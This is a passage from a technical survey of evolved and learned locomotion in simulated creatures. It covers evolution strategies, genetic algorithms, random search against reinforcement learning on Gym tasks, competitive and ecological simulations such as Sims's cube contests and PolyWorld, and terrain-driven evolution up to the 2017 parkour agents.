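Their main innovation was how they divided the work among computers. A computer produces random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Each worker had the seeds of all the others, so after a trial it sent out only its score, and every worker could then reconstruct all the perturbations and compute the same update. In policy-gradient training, workers usually exchange whole gradients, with one number for every weight, and the humanoid network in the team's released code has about 167,000 weights.

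Evolution strategies trained the humanoid to a score of 6,000, the usual threshold for solving the task, in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and in about 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Leading reinforcement-learning methods needed about a day. The extra cores shortened the training time but did not reduce the total computation, which was roughly 200 core-hours on the single machine and 240 on the cluster.

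The evolution strategy needed more simulated experience than reinforcement learning on some tasks and less on others. The table compares it with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. A value of 2 means the evolution strategy needed twice as many time steps as TRPO to make the same progress.

| Body | 25% of TRPO's final progress | 50% | 75% | 100% |
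|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.05 | 6.94 |
| Walker | 0.41 | 5.69 | 8.02 | 7.88 |

The team reported that the method needs at most ten times as much data as TRPO, but that figure applies to the worst cases. The method learned the beginnings of every gait with less data than TRPO, and was slow to refine them only on the hopper and the walker.

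The program replaced the scores with their ranks so that one lucky creature could not dominate an update. For the hopper and the swimmer, it also rounded each action to one of ten values, because otherwise small changes to the weights changed the movement too little for the search to learn from them.

Some humanoids trained with the evolution strategy also learned to walk sideways or backward. The humanoid's score rewards speed in one fixed direction and staying upright, with penalties for effort and hard impacts, but it doesn't depend on which way the body faces. Salimans and colleagues never saw these gaits with TRPO and took them as a sign that their method explores differently. That is plausible, since a change to the weights lasts a whole episode, but the gaits are not unique to evolution strategies. Heess and colleagues also saw a variety of humanoid gaits with reinforcement learning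 in 2017.

### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

An evolution strategy moves a single list of parameters along an estimated gradient, much as reinforcement learning does. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) tested whether a plain genetic algorithm, which estimates no gradient, could also train large networks. The algorithm used truncation selection and no crossover. For the humanoid, it kept the best 625 of about 12,500 networks, made copies of them with a small random change to every weight, and carried the best network over unchanged.

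The largest networks had more than four million weights and played Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The genetic algorithm did roughly as well on these games as an evolution strategy and two well-known reinforcement-learning methods. For each network, the program stored only the random seeds that generated its initial weights and later mutations, a few thousand bytes in total.

The humanoid's network was smaller, with about 167,000 weights, though the largest network Such and colleagues knew of in evolutionary robotics had only 1,560. The genetic algorithm produced humanoids that walked well, but its median score took about 1,500 generations to pass 6,000, while the evolution strategy needed about 100. Its final performance was also slightly worse.

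Such and colleagues could not explain the gap, which surprised them because genetic algorithms had a good record with robot gaits. One possible reason is that an evolution strategy combines the results of thousands of perturbations into one step, whereas a child in their genetic algorithm gets only its parent's weights plus one random change. But the same difference applies to the Atari games, where the genetic algorithm kept up.

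Such and colleagues then showed that novelty search can help a genetic algorithm, using an image-based version of Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze. When the algorithm selected for score, it got stuck in one of the dead ends, as did DQN, a reinforcement-learning method. A2C, another reinforcement-learning method, got stuck elsewhere. The genetic algorithm found the goal when it selected for novelty instead, using a network with over four million weights.

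The evolution strategy did worst. In 8 of 10 runs it stopped near a narrow corridor before reaching the main trap. Such and colleagues think this is because it maximizes the average score of the perturbed population. If a few robots get through the corridor but most crash into its walls, the average falls and the search moves away from the corridor, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps the few that got through.

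The experiment supports novelty search on deceptive tasks, but the comparison favored it. The reinforcement-learning methods explored only in their default ways, and novelty search used the robot's final position as its behavior descriptor, which suits a maze very well. In a companion paper, however, the team combined novelty search with an evolution strategy and found that this also helped networks get past deceptive scores on standard reinforcement-learning tasks.

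### Walking without a neural network

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) simplified the controller instead of the search. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, they used a policy-gradient method to train linear policies, which compute each torque as a weighted sum of the sensor readings and have no hidden neurons or memory. They also tried a slightly richer policy that passes random mixtures of the readings through sine functions, and trained only the weights applied to the results.

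The richer policy beat published neural-network scores on five of six Gym tasks. The linear policy clearly beat them only on the swimmer, but came within about 14 percent on the others. It also trained almost 20 times as fast because it had so few weights.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, combined the two simplifications. Their method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), perturbs the weights of a linear policy and follows the estimated slope, as an evolution strategy does. Despite the name, it doesn't simply sample controllers at random and keep the best. The update to the table of weights *M* is

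new M = M + α / (b · σᵣ) · sum over the *b* best directions of [r(M + νδ) − r(M − νδ)] · δ

Here δ is a random direction, ν is the size of the perturbation, and *r* is the total reward of one trial. The basic method is more than fifty years old, and Mania and colleagues made three additions:

- They divide each step by σᵣ, the standard deviation of the rewards used in it. On the humanoid, reward differences grow enormously during training, because a small change can make a fast walker fall. Without the division, the steps at iteration 300 would be about a thousand times larger than at the start.
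- They rescale every sensor reading by its running mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, a change to the weight on a reading of about 95 would have far more effect than the same change to the weight on a reading between −1 and 1.
- They drop the directions in which neither perturbation scored well.

For example, suppose the program tries three directions and keeps the best two.

| Direction | Reward for M + νδ | Reward for M − νδ | Better of the two | Kept? |
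|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | 120 | 80 | 120 | Yes |
| δ₂ | 60 | 55 | 60 | No |
| δ₃ | 100 | 130 | 130 | Yes |

The four remaining rewards have a standard deviation of 19.2. The step is α / (2 × 19.2) × (40δ₁ − 30δ₃), or α × (1.04δ₁ − 0.78δ₃), which moves the policy toward δ₁ and away from δ₃.

In the humanoid task, a linear policy maps 376 readings to 17 torques, so it has 6,392 weights. The best policies that augmented random search (ARS) found scored more than 11,500, the highest reward in the literature at the time. ARS also needed much less computing time than the evolution strategy to reach a reward of 6,000.

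| Method | Processor cores | Median time to 6,000 | Total core time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 18 | 657 minutes | 197 hours |
| Evolution strategy | 1,440 | 10 minutes | 240 hours |
| ARS | 48 | 21 minutes | 16 hours |

Because each run took so little compute, Mania and colleagues could repeat their experiments with 100 random seeds per task, when fewer than ten was usual. ARS succeeded with about 70 percent of the seeds on five of the six tasks, but with only 20 percent on the two-legged walker. The fastest quarter of the humanoid runs reached a reward of 6,000 within 13 minutes, while the slowest quarter took more than 45. Some of the slow runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backward or spun around.

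These figures make the usual comparisons look unreliable. If a method succeeds with 70 percent of seeds, a three-seed test has a 34 percent chance of showing only successes. The score above 11,500 is the best result from three seeds and many settings.

Deep reinforcement learning outscored ARS on some tasks. After ten million time steps on the half-cheetah, ARS scored about 5,000, compared with about 11,500 for Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning method that reuses data from earlier policies. Soft Actor-Critic also scored higher on the ant. On the two-legged walker, PPO scored about 3,500 after one million steps, compared with 894 for ARS. Mania and colleagues took the other methods' scores from published papers and did not rerun them.

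### Were the tests too easy?

Mania and colleagues concluded that if a simple search over a table of weights can match elaborate methods, the tasks may not need those methods, and success on them is weak evidence that a method is good. With only a handful of tasks, researchers may also have fitted their methods to these particular bodies, and one method might beat another by exploiting peculiarities of the simulator.

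Humanoid scores can mislead because the humanoid earns 5 points for every time step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured learning speed with a threshold of 5,280, only slightly more than standing still earns. A score of 11,500 is about 6,500 points better than standing still, while a score of 6,000 is only about 1,000 better. The bonus also led ARS to learn to stand still, much as motionless creatures win when a distance score has heavy penalties. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final tests.

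They also objected that a paper may report how many trials a method needs to learn a task but leave out the trials spent choosing its settings. In their own work, dropping the worst directions cut the trials needed for the two-legged walker from 89,600 to 24,000, but it also added another setting to tune.

As an alternative test, they proposed a control problem with linear equations, for which engineers can calculate the best possible controller. On one such problem, a method that first estimated the equations from data needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than ARS. Random search can therefore compare well with reinforcement learning and still use far more samples than necessary.

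There is strong evidence that simple controllers can solve these tasks, but weaker evidence that such controllers are easy to find. ARS could not train the humanoid until it rescaled the sensor readings, and even then it needed more than 140,000 trials. The methods also differed in their half-cheetah scores.

The suggestion about simulator quirks has the least support, because Mania and colleagues raised it as a possibility but did not test it. Odd gaits are not evidence for it, since a one-legged hop can be physically realistic and still score well. Running the evolved controllers in a more accurate simulator would show which gaits depend on the original simulator's errors.

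### What flat ground leaves out

Rajeswaran and colleagues identified a more concrete fault in the Gym tasks. The creature always starts in nearly the same position, and for most bodies the trial ends if it falls, so a policy can do well by learning a single repeating cycle. Their trained walker moved well when it started upright, but a small push knocked it over and it could not get up. Their swimmer could not turn back after something changed its heading.

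They changed the tasks to see whether the policies could learn more. Some trials started with the walker lying on the ground, the swimmer and the ant started facing random directions, and a fall no longer ended the trial. They also weakened some bodies or made them heavier, which produced more realistic movement. The richer policy learned to get up and then walk, and with 500 sine functions it scored higher than a neural network. The linear policy also learned to get up, but it walked less efficiently. The creatures trained from varied starting positions resisted pushes best, although none had been pushed during training.

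However, the new tasks also specified more of the desired behavior, adding penalties if the walker held its torso at the wrong height or the swimmer faced the wrong way. So the experiment shows that varied starts help, but not that they would have been enough on their own.

Even these harder versions took place on flat ground, so the creature had no obstacles to see and prepare for, and one gait at one speed was enough. The agents that Heess and colleagues trained on obstacle courses had to adjust their movements to the terrain.

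### Evolution on massively parallel simulators

In 2017 the evolution strategy's great advantage was that its workers hardly had to communicate. Simulators that run on graphics processors (GPUs) have since weakened that advantage. They can simulate thousands of copies of a creature at once on the same chip that trains the network, so reinforcement learning no longer has to move data between machines. *EvoRL* (Zheng, Cheng and Tan, 2025) reports that one such simulator trained policies 100 to 1,000 times as fast as older simulators that ran on ordinary processors.

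Zheng and colleagues ran the evolution strategy on one GPU up to 60 times as fast as a widely used version that ran on ordinary processor cores, but they write that evolutionary methods usually perform worse than the best reinforcement learning. Their benchmark compared four evolutionary methods with one another in Brax, a GPU simulator whose locomotion tasks are used to test both kinds of method, according to *Beyond Speedups* (2026). ARS, here used with neural networks, did best on the half-cheetah and the two-legged walker, and the evolution strategy did best on the hopper and the ant.

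Larger networks did not reliably improve scores. On the ant, the evolution strategy's best score was 3,225 with 16 neurons in each hidden layer and 2,357 with 256, while ARS's best score fell from 2,369 to 350. CMA-ES could not run with the larger networks because its covariance matrix did not fit in the GPU's 24 gigabytes of memory. The connections between two layers of 256 neurons alone would need a matrix of about 17 gigabytes.

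In a 2026 experiment on a four-legged robot, Godin-Dubois and colleagues found no clear winner on speed alone between an evolution strategy and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. This is the best recent evidence from a direct comparison, but it covers only one small body, and much current work involves humanoids or robots on rough ground.

Evolution has done better than deep reinforcement learning when the task changes as the creature learns. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) had a half-cheetah run over obstacles that grew higher along the way. NEAT, the algorithm behind Lehman and Stanley's walkers, scored best. The cheetah trained with PPO ran faster but bumped into the obstacles and often flipped over. When every obstacle had the middle height from the start, NEAT's score dropped and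 PPO's did not, so NEAT seems to have benefited from the gradual increase. When they all had the greatest height, PPO's cheetah got stuck at the first one, while NEAT's got past them mostly by flipping over.

NEAT's advantage over PPO depended on the robot's body. In a maze with seven checkpoints to pass in order, NEAT steered a simple sphere-shaped robot past five on average, while PPO reached only the first. When Nisioti and colleagues replaced the sphere with the ant, which has to walk, NEAT also reached only the first checkpoint. They had tuned PPO on the ant's ordinary locomotion task and NEAT on a logic puzzle, so the settings may account for some of these differences. They also did not test reinforcement-learning methods designed for changing tasks.

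Many researchers now combine the two families. In CEM-RL, a hybrid that Zheng and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning improves half of the population in every round before selection. In another, evolution adjusts the settings of a reinforcement-learning program while it trains.

Recent work on pure evolution strategies uses much larger populations and networks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) builds each perturbation from two thin random matrices instead of one full matrix. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the simplest version needs 512 random numbers instead of 65,536. A GPU can then test more than a million perturbations per update. On reinforcement-learning tasks, the method did as well as an ordinary evolution strategy and ran faster. Its main use so far is in language models, and *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi,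 2026) refines it for models with up to 14 billion parameters. For a walking creature, a larger population gives a less noisy estimate of the fitness slope, but following that slope can still produce a creature that stands still to collect its bonus.

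## Worlds without an explicit fitness function

A creature scored on distance gets the same score whatever the rest of the population does. In a contest, its score depends on an opponent, so a movement that wins in one generation can lose in the next. In a simulated ecology, creatures get no score. Those that find food and mates leave descendants, and the others die out. Researchers turned to contests and ecologies largely because they hoped evolution would keep producing new behavior instead of settling on one gait.

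### A contest over a cube

In a second paper from 1994, Sims pitted his block creatures against each other in pairs. A cube lay in the middle of an arena with one creature on each side, and the two had eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. The program then measured the shortest distance from each creature's surface to the center of the cube, *d₁* and *d₂*, and gave the first creature a score of

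f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

The opponent's score swaps the two distances, so the two scores always average 1.

Suppose the first creature ends 0.5 meters from the center and the second 1.5 meters. They score 1.5 and 0.5. The first creature would have scored 1.71 if it had got to 0.25 meters or shoved its opponent back to 3 meters, because only the ratio of the distances matters. A creature that already touches the cube can hardly get closer, so it gains mainly by keeping its opponent away. If both creatures touched the cube, Sims favored the one that surrounded it more.

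To discourage creatures from falling onto the cube, Sims used a settling period, as in the walking tests, and a slanting plane that forced taller creatures to start farther back.

One contest is a poor test of a creature, because a weak creature may face an even weaker opponent. Sims considered several ways of pairing up a population.

| Pairing | Contests per generation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
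| Everyone against everyone | 44,850 | About 100 hours of simulated time |
| Random pairs | 150 | Scores depend heavily on the draw |
| Knockout tournament | 299 | Early losers may have had bad luck |
| Everyone against the previous generation's best | 299 | The best creature's strategy can change suddenly |

Sims tried several pairing schemes, with one species and with two that bred separately and fought only each other. The scores always average 1, so Sims could not use them to tell which scheme produced better fighters, and he judged the results by eye. He found the "all vs. best" pairing the most interesting, especially with two species.

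### Strategies and counter-strategies

Some species reached the cube within 10 or 20 generations, and others took far longer. They stretched out an arm, toppled forward onto the cube, rolled, crawled like inchworms or, in a few cases, walked. The runs in which both species could reach the cube were more interesting. Some creatures then evolved to push the opponent away, others to cover the cube, and others to knock it aside and follow it. In some runs the two species traded the lead many times, while in others one stayed ahead throughout.

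Sims collected the best creatures from many runs and made them compete. The overall winner batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat an arm-like creature that used its light sensors to follow the cube. Another creature could walk off with the cube, but it started slowly and lost to faster opponents. Most of the creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did. Sims suspected that a species could adapt over generations more easily than evolution could produce an individual that adapts during a contest. He thought more competing species might favor such individuals.

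A run in which the lead keeps changing may not be producing better creatures. If coverers beat grabbers, pushers beat coverers and grabbers beat pushers, a population could cycle through the three strategies forever, with each generation beating the opponents it faces. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) distinguishes progress against current opponents, all past opponents and all possible opponents. Selection directly favors only the first. Sims's final competition was a rough check on the third, because his creatures met opponents from other runs.

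### Creatures that trade blows

Miconi extended the system built with Channon to creatures that fight by hitting each other. Newton's third law makes this awkward. When two equally hard blocks collide, each pushes back on the other with the same force, so an attacker would hurt itself as much as its victim. Miconi's program therefore pauses at each collision and moves one block forward by a single time step while holding the other still. It then does the reverse. The block that would have dug in deeper counts as the attacker, and only the other block takes damage. The score has the same form as Sims's:

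score = 1 + (damage inflicted − damage suffered) / (damage inflicted + damage suffered)

Fighters evolved within a few generations. Some kept one end planted and swept the rest of the body around it, others whirled several limbs like flails, and a few rammed their opponents. They made little use of their sensors, probably because the two creatures started each contest almost touching.

Miconi then used these fighters to test Sims's all-against-best scheme, with 14 runs of 200,000 contests for each variant. Making every creature face the top three opponents instead of one produced significantly better fighters for the same number of contests. Using more than three or four opponents brought no clear gain. Facing the current champion and three champions from earlier generations worked better in the long run than facing three current champions, but the improvement over facing four current champions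 was not statistically significant. These results are for combat and may not hold for contests over the cube.

*CompetEvo* (2024) extends the idea with three kinds of simulated animal whose bodies and fighting strategies develop together. These animals had an advantage in combat over opponents with fixed bodies.

### Energy, mating and death

In the early 1990s, Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of computer programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for processor time and memory, and they mutate through copying errors. A program that copies itself sooner leaves more descendants, so selection occurs without a fitness score. Ray's programs have no bodies, but the same principle works for creatures that have to move to eat.

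In this invented example, a swimmer uses 5 units of energy a minute to stay alive, and each birth takes 60 units from the parent. The swimmer's net energy per minute therefore equals the number of births per hour it has enough energy for.

| Swimmer | Food bits found per minute | Energy spent on strokes per minute | Net energy if a bit holds 20 units | Net energy if a bit holds 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
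| Drifter | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Paddler | 2 | 15 | 20 | 60 |
| Thrasher | 4 | 70 | 5 | 85 |

The drifter starves. When food is low in energy, the paddler has four times as many offspring as the thrasher, but when food is high in energy, the thrasher overtakes it. The energy in the food determines which swimming style spreads, even though the world has no rule about swimming styles.

In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Larry Yaeger describes his simulation PolyWorld, whose organisms see a strip of colored pixels and have neural networks with seven outputs, including eating, mating, fighting, moving and turning. Every action and every neuron uses energy. Dead organisms become food. Two organisms reproduce when they overlap and both switch on their mating output.

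Several ways of life appeared repeatedly:

- In a world whose edges wrapped around, "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate. They bumped into food and one another often enough to survive.
- "Indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring, whom they mated with, killed and ate. They flourished when newborns received energy that their parents did not have to give up, a leak much like those in Sims's early simulators. After Yaeger closed it, they appeared only occasionally.
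- "Edge runners" circled the border of the world, where they met plenty of mates and corpses.
- "Dervishes" evolved in a world with deadly edges, and turned constantly to stay away from them.

Later organisms also learned to circle food and follow one another. But their forward speed is set by a single output, and they have no limbs to coordinate. PolyWorld can therefore show how evolution shapes where and when organisms move, but not how gaits evolve.

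Jeffrey Ventrella's swimmers must reach a mate to reproduce. *Sexual Swimmers* (Ventrella, 1996) describes them as flat creatures made of jointed line segments in a virtual pond. Built-in rhythms bend their joints, and their genes determine the shape of their bodies and the timing of their strokes. Swimmers lose energy by existing, by pushing against the water and by mating. A hungry swimmer heads for food, and a well-fed one heads for a mate. According to *Animated Artificial Life*, Ventrella's earlier simulations had explicitly rewarded speed.

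Over very long runs, the swimmers usually became faster, more energy-efficient and better at turning, and some populations became graceful creatures that undulated with one or two limbs. Locomotion can therefore improve without an explicit fitness function. However, Ventrella did not report how many runs succeeded, and in many runs all the swimmers died before anything interesting evolved.

### Sims's bodies in an open world

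Ventrella proposed putting creatures like Sims's into worlds like Yaeger's. Turk's *Sticky Feet* partly did this, with up to 100 creatures sharing a two-dimensional world. The creatures are point masses joined by oscillating springs, and they move by changing how strongly each point grips the ground. The winner of a fight reproduces.

Miconi's Evosphere is closer to the proposal. Its block-bodied fighters live together on the surface of a small planet, which has no edges to get stuck against. Each starts with the same amount of energy and loses it slowly with time and quickly when hit. If a blow kills a creature, a mutated copy of the killer replaces it. If a creature dies of old age, a descendant of randomly chosen survivors takes its place, so the population stays the same size.

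Little happened until a creature evolved a limb that kept swinging, which carried it around the planet and into its neighbors. Roaming spread quickly, and the number of kills rose sharply. To check that this was natural selection and not luck, Miconi used family trees to measure whether relatives tended to have similar numbers of grandchildren. This correlation was close to zero at the start and rose at the same time as the kills. It is better evidence of selection for movement than Ventrella's description of the swimmers, but it does not identify which inherited trait mattered.

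With one interbreeding population, each run ended with a single successful body. When Miconi divided the population into separate species, one evolved into fast roamers, often worm-like, and the others shrank. Smaller bodies are harder to hit, so the small creatures lived longer and had more chances to reproduce peacefully. The roamers' hunting had in effect created a new niche for their prey.

### Who sets the fitness function?

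Ventrella subtitled the 1996 paper "Emergent Morphology and Locomotion Without a Fitness Function". This is right in the narrow sense that the program never computes a score for a swimmer. But Miconi points out that any simulation needs rules for who dies and who reproduces, and that these rules amount to a fitness function. Miconi calls the written rules the explicit function and the traits that happen to satisfy them the implicit function, which may be hard to predict. Floreano and Urzelai's explicit–implicit axis is a different distinction.

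The designers of these worlds made choices that strongly affected movement. Ventrella set the thickness of the water, the growth rate of food, the distance a swimmer can see and the energy it gains and loses at each step, and hard-wired the swimmers to pursue food and mates. When creatures must reach a mate to reproduce, selecting for reproduction is close to selecting for swimming.

Until a population can sustain itself by mating, Yaeger's PolyWorld may breed new organisms from the best ones so far, using a score that rewards eating, mating, living long and moving. Some runs never needed this stage, but those that did used an explicit fitness function.

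Evolution in Evosphere favored aggression only when killing was rewarded. Without the reward, a killer would only free a place that any survivor's offspring could take, and Miconi's experiments confirmed that this was not enough. The spread of roaming therefore depended on a rule that a person had chosen.

The designer's choices do not fully determine the outcome, however. In *GenePool*, Ventrella describes a later version in which the user chooses what swimmers find attractive. Ventrella made stillness attractive and expected mass extinction, because this preference should have conflicted with swimming to food. Instead, many populations thrived by splitting into two kinds. Most of the creatures were small and hardly moved, while a few had whip-like tails and swam rapidly to mate with them. This split emerged in several runs, although Ventrella had not programmed it.

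Miconi suggests testing whether a world's fitness score is fixed or changing by letting only one creature evolve at a time while the rest of the population stays frozen. If the result is the same, the other creatures' evolution was not shaping it, and the world is equivalent to an ordinary fitness function that nobody has written down.

### Does evolution keep inventing?

Builders of artificial ecologies hope that new behavior will keep appearing without the direct reward that novelty search gives it. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed the best-known way to check this, called activity statistics. They assume that a component, such as a gene variant, probably helps its owners if it lasts much longer than it would by chance. To measure how long components last by chance, they run a "shadow" population in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real one, but the parents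 and the individuals that die are chosen at random.

The method uses two main numbers:

total activity = sum of the ages of all components now present

new activity = (sum of the ages of components that have just outlasted chance) / (number of components present)

Suppose a population has four gene variants that have lasted 100, 40, 12 and 3 generations. In the shadow no variant lasts more than 10, so variants aged 10 to 15 count as new. Total activity is the sum of the ages, 155. New activity is the age of the one new variant divided by the number of variants, 12/4 = 3. If evolution then stalls for 100 generations, the ages might be 200, 140, 112 and 3, the last belonging to a recent mutation. Total activity has risen to 455, but new activity has fallen to zero because no variant is aged 10 to 15. Bedau and Packard class evolution as unbounded only if total activity keeps growing at least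 in proportion to time and new activity stays above zero.

In 1997 Bedau and colleagues applied the method to Evita, a system similar to Tierra but without parasites, and concluded that such systems lack the open-ended pattern of natural evolution. Russell Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs and found that it did not grow. Tierra eventually stops producing anything new.

Miconi demonstrated a weakness in the statistics with a system that assigned each individual a random fitness at birth, unrelated to its genes. Lucky individuals survived a long time and filled the population with copies of their genes, so the system showed high activity even though nothing was adapting. A high reading is therefore good evidence of open-ended evolution only when researchers already know that natural selection is at work.

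The reason evolution levels off in these worlds is less certain. One likely explanation is that their rules allow only a few ways to survive. Once Evosphere contains fast roamers and small creatures that avoid them, a new body has little else to exploit. Miconi therefore puts the version with several species in the second-highest of four classes, where creatures create new opportunities for one another for a while and then stop. Premature convergence probably also contributes, especially in a small, freely mixing population.

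*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the size of the world also affects the behavior that evolves. The largest worlds have more than a million grid cells and over 60,000 agents, each with its own evolved neural network. The agents receive no reward. They collect water, energy and a material called biomass, and when they have enough they can produce a mutated copy of themselves. Agents with a compass evolved to travel inland for food and return to water, and did so more reliably in larger worlds. Agents with vision became better at foraging and attacking.

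These agents move by turning or stepping forward one cell, so, like Yaeger's organisms, they evolve routes rather than gaits. Simulating a jointed body takes far more computation than moving an agent between cells, which probably explains why Evosphere was so much smaller. The 2025 experiments also varied the layout of land and water, but they do not show whether a larger world would keep producing new behavior indefinitely.

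## Behavior from the surroundings, and the 2017 parkour agents

A designer can also seek new behavior by keeping the score the same and changing the surroundings. On flat ground, a creature scored on distance needs only one gait. If a hurdle blocks the track, the same score favors creatures that can get over it. Heess and colleagues based their 2017 experiments on the premise that a simple reward will produce rich, robust behavior if the surroundings are varied enough. They argued that easy obstacles can teach skills that harder ones require, and that variety favors movements that work in many settings over tricks that work in only a few.

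Researchers who evolve bodies have tested parts of this claim, both before 2017 and since.

### Slippery blocks and complex bodies

In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) varied the ground and measured whether bodies became more complex. Their 49 icy worlds consisted of endless rows of slippery blocks. Block height and the gap between blocks each took seven values, doubling from 2.5 centimetres to 1.6 metres. A creature could not push against the tops of the blocks, so it had to reach into the gaps. For each icy world, they ran evolution 100 times there and 100 times on flat ground with good grip, for a total of 9,800 runs.

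Each creature had two mirror-image halves, hinged to a short rod between them. A pattern-producing network shaped the halves, and two oscillators moved the joints. The creatures had no sensors, so they could adapt to the ground only through their shape and rhythm.

The measure of complexity was the variety of curvature on the body's surface:

complexity = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions of the surface's corners with each degree of sharpness. A cube scores zero because all its corners are equally sharp. The winners of the 9,800 runs scored between 0.66 and 3.84.

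When selection favored distance alone, bodies became more complex over the generations in every kind of world, and faster than in control populations that reproduced at the same rate but with randomly chosen parents. But the icy worlds did not consistently produce more complex bodies than flat ground.

Auerbach and Bongard then selected for simplicity as well as distance, so a complex body had an advantage only if it travelled farther than simpler ones. With this change, many of the icy worlds produced significantly more complex bodies than flat ground did. In the worlds with tall blocks and wide gaps, creatures of every shape got trapped. Their bodies ended up simpler than on flat ground because simplicity was the only score they could still improve. Harder ground therefore led to more complex bodies only within a range of difficulty, and only when selection also favored simplicity.

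Worlds where moving was difficult also made it harder to keep the score simple. A score based on the center of mass favored bodies that started high and fell forward, and one based on the rearmost point favored bodies with a spike at the back that swung forward as they fell. The researchers had to write a score that rewarded only moving the whole body.

### Bodies that grow legs during the test

Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, varied the body instead of the ground. Simulated robots with four or six legs had to reach a light 20 metres away, straight ahead or up to 45 degrees to the left. In the main version, a robot started each test as a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as it moved. Once a controller succeeded, evolution continued with robots that finished growing after two thirds of the test, then after one third. In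 the last phase, the robots had full legs from the start.

Bongard compared this with four other schedules, including one in which the robots always had full legs. The experiment took 5,000 runs, 100 for each combination of two robots, five schedules and five light positions.

The growing six-legged robots produced a successful legged walker sooner than the unchanging ones in all five tasks, but the growing four-legged robots did so only in the hardest task. When robots gained legs between phases but kept a fixed body during each test, evolution took longer than with no change at all, because the controllers had to move a new body in every phase.

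Bongard also gave the finished walkers small random pushes. Walkers whose ancestors had grown during their tests generally lost less performance, probably because their controllers had evolved to cope with many relationships between sensors and motors. This fits the idea that variety produces robust movement, though here the variety came from the body, on flat ground. Later results are mixed. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* cites two experiments in which soft robots changed during their lives, and only one found that this made the robots easier to evolve.

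### Harder terrain and growing sets of terrain

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, evolved bodies with up to ten limbs in three worlds. The first was flat, and the second had random stretches of hills, steps and rubble. In the third, the creature also had to push a box across such terrain to a target. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies from scratch with PPO, for 5 million time steps per body. In the first two worlds, the reward was forward speed minus a tiny penalty for effort, and the researchers selected parents by forward progress alone.

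Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each world and trained new controllers for them on eight unfamiliar tasks, such as running back and forth, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing world beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from the hilly world beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility or stability, but did no better at handling objects. The gaps widened when the controllers had only a fifth of the training time.

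This is the best evidence from evolution that harder surroundings produce more versatile bodies, because the retraining separates the body's contribution from the controller's. But the ten bodies from each world came from three evolutionary runs, so they are not independent results. The box-pushing world also had a different goal, and its advantage may come partly from practice at pushing things.

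A test ended when the creature's head dropped below half its starting height, a rule that was separate from the reward. Without it, almost all the creatures fell immediately and moved like snakes, on both hills and flat ground.

The way a designer presents different terrains also matters. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* compares three sets of surroundings for a two-legged walker whose leg sizes evolved together with its controller, with ten runs for each:

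- Flat ground throughout.
- A hand-made rotation of five terrains, one flat and the others with pits, rough ground, stumps or stairs. The terrain changed every five generations, and each obstacle course got harder once a walker did well on it.
- POET, a program that evolves the terrains too. It mutates terrains that its walkers have mastered, and keeps a new one only if the best available walker scores neither too low nor too high on it. It also copies walkers to other terrains where they do better than the residents.

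POET kept the widest range of bodies, and its walkers did best on terrains close to those they had trained on. The walkers from the hand-made rotation did best on the hardest unfamiliar terrain, though they were slower on flat ground and their bodies were less varied. A walker in the rotation had to survive all five terrains in quick succession, which favors a cautious gait. Varied surroundings can therefore produce varied bodies or a robust one, depending on whether each population specializes or has to handle every terrain.

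### Three bodies on random obstacle courses

Heess and colleagues, whose paper became known for its "parkour" videos, kept the bodies fixed and trained only the controllers. They used three bodies: a two-legged walker with 6 motorized joints, confined to a vertical plane; a four-legged creature with 8; and a three-dimensional humanoid with 21.

The program built a new course at random for every trial. The obstacles were hurdles, gaps, walls to steer around, ramps and hills, and platforms to jump onto or crouch under. A course could have one type of obstacle or a mix.

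The policy was a neural network in two parts. One part received only readings from the body, such as joint angles, joint speeds and foot contacts. The other received the height of the ground at a grid of points around the creature. The planar walker had 50 points, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead. The other two bodies had a coarser view that reached 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to each side. The split network learned much faster than one fully connected network. Heess and colleagues trained the policy with a version of PPO that divides the work among many computers.

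The planar walker learned to jump gaps and clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself. It was the only one of the three bodies trained on platforms, and it learned to crouch under them. The four-legged creature learned to jump, steer around walls, and distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to avoid. The humanoid learned to cross gaps and hurdles and run around walls.

### Two tests of the terrain's effect

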